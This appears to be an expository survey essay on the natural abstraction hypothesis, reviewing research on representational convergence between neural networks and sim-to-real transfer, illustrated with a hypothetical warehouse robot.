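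A simplified classifier shows how tests on ordinary pictures can fail to reveal such a mismatch. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the score for "toaster" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and all the weights have the same size w but different signs. If we shift each number up or down at random by a small amount ε, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about √3072 × wε, or 55wε. If we instead choose each shift to match the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by 3,072wε. Both changes shift every number by the same amount, but the deliberate one moves the score about 55 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but they can also withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when someone deliberately searches for a change that causes an error.

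Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that the mismatch comes partly from how people see. Our eyes move constantly and we see objects at many distances, whereas a classifier learns from single sharp frames. So they trained a network on four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with noise and small shifts added. They also combined the predictions of several of the network's layers. Searches against this network produced changes that people could understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the search added a dark outline and left the white parts as snow. Kulveit concludes that learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their architecture makes them handle many scales.

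Later tests weaken this conclusion. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network with the published code and tested it on the standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 picture sets. Under a standard set of attacks, it still labelled 62% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 48% of the CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. But the network's randomness and its unusual method of combining layers had made it harder to find changes to the pictures that would fool it. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged out the randomness and designed their attacks on a version without that method. Accuracy fell to 11% and 14%, respectively. Some of the changes they found made sense to people and others did not.

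Training at several resolutions therefore seems to make a network's errors easier to understand without making its concepts the same as ours. The new results strengthen Kulveit's claim that agreement can fail under pressure, but they cast doubt on his claim that this change of architecture largely repairs the agreement.

An agent's own planning can apply the same kind of pressure. The warehouse agent can lift, carry and stack crates, which gives it far less freedom than someone who can set 3,072 numbers. A slightly wrong concept of an undamaged crate might work for years, but it would be more likely to fail if the agent could also repaint crates, change the lighting or order new materials. Kulveit similarly worries that the concept of goodness language models learn from people may match ours in most conversations but diverge under strong optimisation.

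### Four ways for learners to differ

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* goes further than Kulveit and attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the learners. It gives examples of four kinds of difference that can prevent agreement. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. A program with enough memory may need no concepts at all, since it can store the right action for every situation. Finally, learners that want different things may form different concepts.

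The essay's example is a game on a 6 by 6 board whose squares are each black or white. A program moves a cursor around the board and can change the colour of any square it reaches. System A earns points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. System B earns points for black squares in the central 4 by 4 block and white ones around the rim. Both have to use short programs, so neither can store a separate rule for every square. A would probably come to use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B the concepts "centre" and "rim".

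Knowing A's concepts doesn't help us work out B's. Of the 18 squares in the top half, 8 are in the centre, and the same is true of the bottom half. So knowing which half a square is in gives 0 bits of information about whether it is in the centre, even though A and B have the same board, senses and limits. This is a thought experiment, but the prediction seems plausible for programs that only play this game.

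A defender of natural abstractions can answer each example by adding the condition that the learners have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. The essay objects that the hypothesis then comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

### The reply from general capability

One defender, in the comments on the essay, accepted only the condition about surroundings. The defender argued that learners with different senses can still converge, but need more capability. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but we developed concepts of both once we had the science. Different goals and constraints shouldn't prevent convergence either, as long as they reward general competence and the learner achieves it. If such learners still failed to converge, the defender said, that would count against the hypothesis.

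The reasoning is that only a learner with enormous amounts of computing power or data could do without natural abstractions. A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly argued that all learners face pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. The reader wrote that if convergence required more shared pressures than these, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting.

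Another commenter suggested changing the board game so that both systems share a board. System A would then have to predict B's moves, and if it were capable enough, it would learn the concepts "centre" and "rim" to do so, even though its own score doesn't depend on them.

Wentworth discussed the role of goals with the researcher Martín Soto. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) suggested that the pressure of a gas is a useful concept only because we care about large-scale patterns. Wentworth replied that pressure would be just as natural for someone who cared about the later position of a single particle, because the particles move chaotically and that person would have nothing better to predict the position from. But he agreed that the natural summaries depend on what an observer's senses can distinguish.

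He also explained why some goals lead to broad concepts. In a game that reveals how to win only near the end, players have to gather resources and information useful for many possible aims. They therefore need a wide range of concepts and the ability to learn new ones quickly.

The warehouse agent is in nearly the opposite position, because its reward never changes. The reply from general capability gives little reason to expect such a narrow learner to share our concepts. It applies better to an agent that first learned from a wide range of text and images. But greater capability also makes an agent better at finding things that fit its concepts and not ours, so the agents most likely to share our concepts are also the best at finding cases where any remaining mismatch matters.

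### What information theory leaves to the learner

One reader of Kulveit's post argued that if concepts are clusters of similar things, natural concepts require a natural measure of similarity. Colours that are close together when we describe them by their red, green and blue content may be far apart when we describe them by hue, saturation and lightness.

Another reader replied that research on natural abstractions uses information theory to avoid this problem. The information that two quantities share stays the same when we relabel the values of each in any reversible way, so nobody has to decide which values are close together. In the reader's example, a smooth distortion had spread out dots from two sources until no clusters were visible. A learner could still work out that there were two sources and guess fairly well which one each dot came from.

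This seems a good answer on similarity, but the definitions still depend on how we divide a system into parts. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Chan and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of a central point, so each particle's position gives information about the other's. If we instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, this shared information can disappear.

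A robot's body can make this choice. Suppose a gripper has a force sensor in each of its two fingers. The two readings follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, because a heavy crate pushes on both fingers. The information they share is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose another gripper reports the average of the two forces and the difference between them. We can convert either pair of readings into the other, so both pairs carry the same information, but the average and the difference share 0 bits. Under a definition based on what the parts have in common, something like the crate's weight counts as an abstraction for the first gripper, but nothing does for the second. An agent with the second gripper could still learn about weight from the average, but the definition gives no reason to expect that the agent will.

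Lang, Chan and Jenner also object that information theory ignores how much computation a task takes. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information in the input and still be useless to anyone who needs the input. Two learners' natural latents could therefore determine each other, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires, even though neither learner could translate between them. A goal might then have an exact counterpart in the new model, but the agent couldn't find that counterpart.

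Their other criticisms date from 2023, and later work has partly answered one of them. The older theorems describe information that survives over infinite distances, but a gear's rotation matters a few feet away and not in another galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers finite data. It doesn't show that natural abstractions form a discrete set, though, which Wentworth believes they do. Lang, Chan and Jenner note that Charlie Steiner, another critic, suspects there may be too many very similar abstractions. That would weaken the reply from general capability, which assumes that less capable learners choose from a limited set of shared abstractions.

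### Physics or bodies

The objection is partly reassuring for an agent that moves from a simulator to reality. The agent keeps the same network, and usually the same limits on memory and speed, so it keeps even its peculiar concepts. If it learned an odd concept of damage in the simulator, it may apply that concept quite consistently to real crates. But its goal may never have been about damage as people understand it, and accurate physics in the simulator wouldn't correct that by itself.

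Suppose a simulator perfectly reproduces how cracks spread through timber, but the agent perceives the simulated warehouse only through a blurry ceiling camera, without touch or sound. If concepts depend heavily on the body, the agent may learn that "damaged" means visibly broken. Sharper cameras in the real warehouse would then show it hairline cracks for the first time, and its training would not have connected them with its goal. If concepts depend mainly on the world, a sufficiently capable agent could infer the hidden cracks from crates that later collapse in the simulator, much as people inferred that radio waves exist.

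On the second view, developers should therefore concentrate on friction, fracture and whatever other physics matters for the task. On the first, they would also need to match the simulated agent's senses and movements to the real robot's, and give the agent tasks varied enough to require the concepts the developers care about.

Agreement between similar agents in one simulator can't settle the question, since both views predict it. The following experiments could do more.

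| Experiment | If concepts depend mainly on the world | If concepts depend heavily on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Same physics, different bodies and senses | Concepts become more alike as agents become more capable | Large differences remain even between capable agents |
| Same body and tasks, different physics | Concepts change where the relevant physics changes | Concepts change less than they do with a new body |
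| Same world, goals that differ by small steps | Agents choose from a few distinct concepts | Concepts shift gradually with the goal |
| Search for whatever best fits one agent's concept | Very different learners still recognise the result | Very different learners reject it |

The experiment with different bodies needs the most care. If one agent has no way to detect cracks, even indirectly, its failure to form the concept counts against neither view. The agents also need tasks broad enough to reward general competence, or a defender of natural abstractions can say that the tasks were too narrow for the agents' concepts to converge. Researchers should also include people in the search experiment, because networks of different designs may share mistakes.

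Some concepts may depend on the learner more than others. *Convergence of abstractions* points out that people largely share concepts like "cat" and "pain" but disagree about where blue ends and green begins, or how "freedom" applies to a case. The researcher Alex Altair, quoted in *Abstractions are not Natural*, suggested measuring how far two systems' goals must differ before their concepts differ substantially. If only extreme differences in goals had this effect, a concept could be natural in a useful sense even if a learner with very unusual goals would never form it.

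## Measurements of how similar trained networks' representations are

If very different learners come to use the same concepts, this should be visible inside existing networks. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. Researchers usually record this pattern from one layer, as a long list of numbers. The seventeenth neuron in one network has nothing to do with the seventeenth neuron in another, so comparing the lists number by number doesn't work. Researchers can instead work out which inputs have representations that lie close together in each network, and then check whether the same inputs are close together in both.

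### Three ways to compare two networks

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers give both networks the same n items and find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_A(i) is the set of item i's nearest neighbours in network A, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set in network B. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average.

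Suppose two networks each encode five warehouse objects as a single number, and we look at the two nearest neighbours of each object.

| Object | Number in A | Number in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 0 | 4 | box, barrel | trolley, barrel | 1 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | crate, barrel | barrel, crate | 2 |
| Barrel | 3 | 1 | box, crate | box, crate | 2 |
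| Forklift | 10 | 9 | trolley, barrel | trolley, crate | 1 |
| Trolley | 12 | 6 | forklift, barrel | crate, forklift | 1 |

The networks share 7 of the 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. If we count only the nearest neighbour, they agree about the barrel and the forklift, and the score falls to 0.4, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. Both networks separate containers from vehicles, but they arrange the objects within each group differently.

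Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the distances at once. Let X hold one network's representations, with a row for each item and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the other's. After subtracting the average of each column, we calculate

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also runs from 0 to 1. When each network has only one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between them, which is 0.58 for the five objects. Large gaps dominate the result. If both networks placed the forklift and the trolley 100 units further away, CKA would rise to 0.998, even though the networks would still agree on the nearest neighbour of only three objects out of five.

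Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and train only a small adapter between them. If the combined network still performs the task well, the two representations are compatible at that depth.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns agreement in information, whereas nearest neighbours and CKA depend on distances, so these measures don't quite test the theorem. Suppose one network encodes temperature as T and another as 2 to the power T. Each encoding determines the other, but 12 degrees is closer to 13 than to 10 in the first network and closer to 10 in the second. Two networks can therefore share concepts and still score low. Stitching is a closer test of agreement in information because the adapter can learn to convert between encodings, although a powerful adapter may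 also do some of the computation itself.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Text and pictures correspond to the shadows, and the world corresponds to what casts them. The idea is close to the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it adds that networks' representations should agree more as the networks become more capable.

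Huh and colleagues expect this partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so the representations of networks that must do more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks can also express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to learn the best representation.

In a comparison of 78 vision models, the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out a weakness in such comparisons. Strong models trained on the same data may be alike because they all learned its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is better evidence about the world.

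Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

These learners have much less in common than two vision models do. They still share the human-made environment that Kulveit described, because people chose both the pictures and the captions.

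### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can appear more similar when they are not. First, if a representation has many dimensions compared with the number of test items, CKA is well above 0 even between sets of random numbers. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144 even if no layers really match.

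Their correction is to shuffle the items, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescale the original score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$$

If the score rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.50 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.40, the calibrated score falls from 0.20 to about 0.17.

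Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic version, because two networks that matched in all their distances would also have the same neighbours.

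### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the collection. If the collection contains only a few cars, two networks may pick the same ones because there are no closer matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a much larger collection, the two models' choices are both sensible but no longer match, because the vision model finds another car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

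Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. That is still above the chance score of less than 0.000001, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The text–image score also held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection so that it always contained the nearest 1%, which is 150,000 neighbours among 15 million items.

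Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories without sharing the arrangement of things inside them. Longer captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, improvement stopped at captions of about 100–250 words. With long captions, text and image models reached 83–92% of the CKA that vision models reach with each other, but only 51–58% on a stricter measure that ranks all the distances. Within single categories, however, the stricter measure gave 77–85%, so the models may share some structure finer than a category.

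Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. When they measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to vision models did not exceed the level the earlier trend had already reached. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to plain text prediction.

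Broad agreement between representations may be enough for the warehouse agent if its goal only requires distinguishing crates from forklifts. A goal about damage depends on differences between individual crates, where agreement between different kinds of learners is weakest or least certain.

### Untrained networks

Shuffling captions shows how much similarity comes from chance, but two networks can also be similar because of their design. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while untrained versions with random weights averaged 0.864. The mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 5) was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones.

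Unrelated networks would share only about 0.6% of their nearest neighbours, so chance can't explain the nearest-neighbour result. A more likely explanation is that an untrained language model still combines the words it receives in a way that depends on its design, so two problems with similar wording will probably end up close together whatever the model's weights. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling test would count this as real agreement, because the agreement disappears when the pairs are broken up.

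Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and become less so with training, and that much of the reported similarity comes from architecture. They say this limits the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. Their averages don't rule out the possibility that training replaces similarity based on wording with a smaller amount of similarity based on meaning. The comparison between pictures and captions is less affected by this problem, because a picture and its caption share no wording that untrained networks could preserve.

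The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although mathematics went the other way. They encoded the problems similarly and then processed them differently. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a simple test could predict whether the model would answer correctly, but only 0.274 in the layers after that point.

### Replies from the defenders

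Phillip Isola, the senior member of Huh's team, told Quanta Magazine that cases of convergence are more informative than cases without it, because science looks for what is universal. Alexei Efros, who worked with Koepke and has advised three of the four people on Huh's team, thinks the differences are more revealing. Isola's view makes sense for someone looking for a general theory of learning, but it is less useful for predicting whether a particular goal will transfer, since that depends on whether the goal's concept is one that different networks share.

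Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why neighbours might match when distances don't. They suppose that every object has a small set of attributes, the same for all models, and that a model represents an object roughly as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. Different models choose different directions and weights, and add some error:

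$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M(X)) + \eta$$

Z(X) lists the attributes as ones and zeros, M(X) holds the weights, A holds the directions and η is the error. Objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in every good model, but the exact distances between them will depend on the model's A and M.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a representation down into a few active features. These features often matched better across text and image models than the original representations did. Agreement between language models was also higher for common words than for rare ones. The results suggested that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as rare would have about ten times the error. If the same holds for objects, agents trained in a simulator where crates rarely break may each represent broken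 crates roughly and differently, even if they all represent intact crates in the same way.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic reply, gives a general theory of such hypotheses and ranks tests of similarity by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it would also pass the other. For example, two networks that match in all their distances must have the same nearest neighbours, but networks with the same nearest neighbours can have different distances. On this ranking, the original Platonic claim is about the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence came from nearest neighbours, which are close to the weakest. Some of the later studies disagree because they applied tests of different strengths.

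Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in Koepke's large collections to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger collection. In their own experiment, the text–image score fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. Each doubling of the collection cut that score by about a third, compared with about 14% for pairs of vision models and less than 1% for copies of one language model with different random starting weights. Scores from collections of different sizes are therefore hard to compare unless the neighbourhood covers the same share of each. The change of scale doesn't remove the disagreement between text and image models, though, because if they had the same representation, their neighbours would match at every scale.

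Their criticism of the calibration result does more damage. Even with shuffled items, CKA has an average value of

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1}$$

where P_A and P_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two representations use. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions each, this is about 0.10, and with 300 it is about 0.29. The corresponding value for the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 is about 0.01 for every pair of layers. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the threshold for CKA tends to follow whichever layers have the most effective dimensions, and these may not be the layers that match best. If that threshold rises faster than the score, calibration can reverse a real trend.

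Shi and colleagues found such changes in some families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its similarity to vision models. Calibration changed this correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, where they tested only three sizes, but barely changed it in the Pythia family (0.93 to 0.89). When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

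Their results also make the local evidence less secure than Gröger and colleagues suggested. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the trend in the mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.84 when they prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, which includes clipping extreme values, but −0.92 when they used simple rescaling without clipping. Because the trend changes direction with how the data are prepared, it is weak support for the claim that better networks converge on reality. The finding that text and image models agree about broad categories well above chance doesn't depend on this trend, and none of the tests has overturned it.

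### Networks that predict simulated worlds

World models are closer to the warehouse agent than language and vision models are, because they learn to predict how an environment changes in response to actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether world models also come to resemble each other.

Each of Li and colleagues' models had a fixed vision encoder, which turned a simulated picture into numbers, and a predictor, which learned to forecast the encoder's output for the next picture. The predictors all had the same six-layer design, but the encoders differed. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are transformers with different kinds of visual training, and ResNet is an older convolutional network, which builds up its representation of a picture from small patches. The team trained the predictors separately in five simulated environments, which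 involved navigation, pushing an object, and moving rope and loose grains. They used the predictor built on a small version of DINOv2 as a reference because it planned best overall.

Over ten passes through the training data, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the reference in most environments. The larger DINOv2 versions were similar from the start, and the ResNet predictor stayed very different. Poor planning can't fully explain the ResNet predictor's difference, because in one maze the ResNet model reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than the larger DINOv2 models, which resembled the reference much more closely.

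The encoders were already somewhat similar to one another, so the predictors might have inherited their similarity. Li and colleagues checked this by measuring the encoders separately. After one pass through the data, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than the encoders were, but their similarity had often risen again by the tenth pass. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders as this happened, so the recovery seems to come from learning to predict the same environment. With up to 50 passes, however, similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed level.

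Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together and had the combined models plan actions in two navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall. On its own, the DINOv2 model succeeded in 100% of attempts in PointMaze and 90% in Wall, the SigLIP model in 100% and 86%, and the MAE model in 88% and 56%.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
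| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The high success rates in PointMaze could partly reflect what the adapters learned. The failures in Wall show that an adapter can't make just any two halves work together, which makes the successes there more convincing. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the MAE model's weaker planning in Wall, but that can't be the full explanation, because the complete MAE model succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Its early layers may omit information, or encode it in a different form, that its own later layers can recover but other models' later layers can't.

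Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested whether linear formulas called probes could read positions and scores from the internal activity of two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS predicts the game as a sequence of symbols, and DIAMOND generates pictures by removing noise. Zhang trained the probes on the true values, taken from the game's memory. A probe's R² is 1 if it is always right, 0 if it does no better than guessing the average, and negative if it does worse.

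Probes recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with a best R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. The same kind of probe failed on the raw pixels, with an R² of −1.31, so the models had made this position much easier to read. For the ball's vertical position, R² reached only 0.58 in IRIS and 0.57 in DIAMOND. In Pong, where the screen is simpler, probes recovered the ball's position from both models with an R² of at least 0.95. They also recovered the paddle's position and the score in Breakout almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of what the models learned, because a probe could already read both from the pixels with an R² above 0.998.

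Zhang also pushed the activity inside IRIS along the direction that a probe had found for the ball or paddle. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is modest evidence that the model uses the ball's position, since a larger push in almost any direction would probably have a larger effect. Another test replaced parts of the model's input one at a time. Replacing the corner of the screen that contains the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted symbols.

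### What a shared simulator can hide

Real balls have positions, but the score in Breakout exists only because a programmer put it into the game. Like the damage number in the warehouse simulator, the score appears on the screen, so representing it accurately helps a model predict the screen. Two world models of Breakout could therefore represent the score in the same way, and a similarity measure would count this the same as a shared representation of the ball.

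The same problem affects the five environments that Li and colleagues used. All the predictors for an environment learned from the same simulator and shared a design. Their growing similarity is good evidence that different visual inputs can lead to a common representation of that simulator. It doesn't show which parts of the representation reflect regularities that also hold in reality and which reflect simulator artefacts, because both would produce the same scores. The warning in Quanta about shared datasets applies more strongly here, since a simulator's quirks never vary.

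Suppose simulated crates break only when hit above a certain speed, while real crates break at lower speeds when hit on a corner. Two predictors trained in the simulator might learn to sort collisions only by speed. Each collision would then have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score would be 1. On real collisions, the predictors might still agree completely and be wrong about every crate that broke from a slow knock on a corner.

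Even if networks' representations of real collisions agreed perfectly, that would not settle what the shared representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that separate models often align, but rejects the inference that a Platonic reality lies behind them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a pattern of activity occurs both when a system sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light, correlation alone can't tell us whether the pattern stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses. Similarly, knocks, scuffs and stored numbers occur together in the warehouse simulator, so correlation alone can't tell us which of them a pattern stands for.

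Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the representation. For an agent with a goal, this means finding which changes in the representation alter its choices, then separating the knock, the scuff and the number to see which one the agent responds to. Similarity scores don't involve the agent's choices, and if every network in the comparison learned from the same simulator, they don't involve reality either.

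## Direct comparisons of learning in simulation with learning from the real world

Researchers can train one network on a simulated world and another on its real counterpart, then measure how similar the networks become. This tests whether the two worlds yield the same concepts. They can also give real inputs to a network trained in simulation, which tests whether its concepts still pick out the right things. The second test matters more for the transfer prediction, because an agent moved from the simulator to the real world still uses the network it trained in simulation.

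### A robot arm, rendered and photographed

In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) ran an unusually well-controlled version of the second test. Inside a closed, evenly lit box, a robot arm held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. Seven things varied: the object's colour (six options), shape (six) and size (two), the background colour (three), the camera height (three), and the angles of two joints in the arm (40 each). The team photographed all 1,036,800 combinations and rendered each one twice, once crudely and once so realistically that people could hardly tell the realistic renderings from photographs.

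This should be an easy case for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the same seven quantities generate all three sets of pictures. The networks were variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a few numbers and try to rebuild the picture from them. Nobody told them about colour or shape. Gondal and colleagues trained 270 of them and checked whether each quantity had a number to itself. One of their measures was the mutual information gap, which for a single quantity g is

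$$\frac{I(z_1; g) - I(z_2; g)}{H(g)}$$

H(g) is the entropy of the quantity, and the other two terms are the information about it in the network's most informative number and in the second most informative. Colour has six equally common values, so its entropy is 2.58 bits. If the most informative number contains 2 bits about colour and the second contains 0.5, the gap is 1.5/2.58, or 0.58.

Networks scored clearly better on the kind of picture they had learned from, and those trained on either set of renderings did poorly on the photographs. But the measure is demanding, because a network that spread its information about colour evenly over several numbers would score 0 without having lost any of it. So the result shows that the match between individual numbers and quantities broke down on real surfaces and lenses, though the concepts may have partly survived.

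Knowledge about how to learn such scenes transferred better than what the networks had learned. The team picked whichever method and settings had done best on renderings, and measured how often that choice beat a random one on photographs. Chance would give 50%. The result was 72% with the realistic renderings and 78% with the crude ones. This is encouraging for an agent that keeps learning in the real warehouse, but it doesn't help one that stops learning when training ends.

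### Streets in photographs and in a video game

Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023), in *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, tried the first kind of test. They trained copies of the same object detector separately on photographs taken from cars and on street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They ran the trained detectors on 200 of the photographs and used centred kernel alignment to compare the detectors layer by layer. Similarity was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers but only 0.05–0.2 in the layers that output which objects are present.

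The high scores in the early layers are weak evidence of what the game teaches, because all the detectors started from the same backbone, a stack of layers already trained on real photographs. In one version the team froze the backbone, so the game could not change it, and the average similarity to the photograph-trained detector was about the same. The results therefore don't establish that the game and the real world teach the same edges and textures but different objects.

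The low scores in the late layers are more informative, because those layers started from random weights. In those layers, two detectors trained on the game resembled each other about twice as much as either resembled the one trained on photographs. But the team didn't compare detectors trained on two different collections of photographs, and those detectors might have differed just as much. The team also shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels for the comparison, while training used 416 by 416.

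Transfer worked much better in one direction than in the other, which a similarity score can't show because it is the same in both directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector trained on photographs scored 0.43 on photographs and 0.44 on the game, while the detectors trained on the game scored about 0.89 on the game and 0.12 on photographs. An agent that leaves a simulator has to transfer in the harder direction, from simulation to the real world.

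### Grid cells in simulated navigators

Animals also learn in the real world, so researchers can compare simulated learners with brains. Rats and other mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at many places arranged in a regular triangular lattice. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track its position in a simulated arena from its speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like responses. The network had little in common with a rat and was not trained to produce a lattice, so this looked like strong evidence of convergence.

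However, the network was trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one location, and the modellers had to decide what that activity looked like. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained thousands of networks, varying such choices. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed lattices, and those that did needed place cells whose responses had a particular shape and width. The researchers concluded that such results may depend more on the modellers' choices than on the task of navigation.

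Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that existing theory already predicted which choices would produce lattices, so failures under other choices were to be expected. That explains the pattern, but it also means that the lattice depends on the choice. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and another group of co-authors removed the place cells and trained a network to give different places different internal codes, and the same place the same code whichever route led there. Lattices of several sizes emerged, as they do in animals. The modellers still chose the objective, but they derived it from what any good code for space would need.

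The lattice may be the wrong test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it is only one format for encoding position. Networks with and without lattices could usually track where they were. In the earlier experiments, this is weak evidence of a shared concept, because the place-cell targets already encoded position. The 2023 result is better evidence, since no target specified what code the network should use.

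### Pictures that a network can tell apart

A network trained in a simulator may detect that real images differ from simulated ones even when people can't. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used a model to caption 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then used four image generators to produce 32,200 synthetic images from the captions. A network then distinguished the photographs from the synthetic images almost perfectly. A robot simulator's renderings are probably at least as easy to distinguish from photographs as these generated images are.

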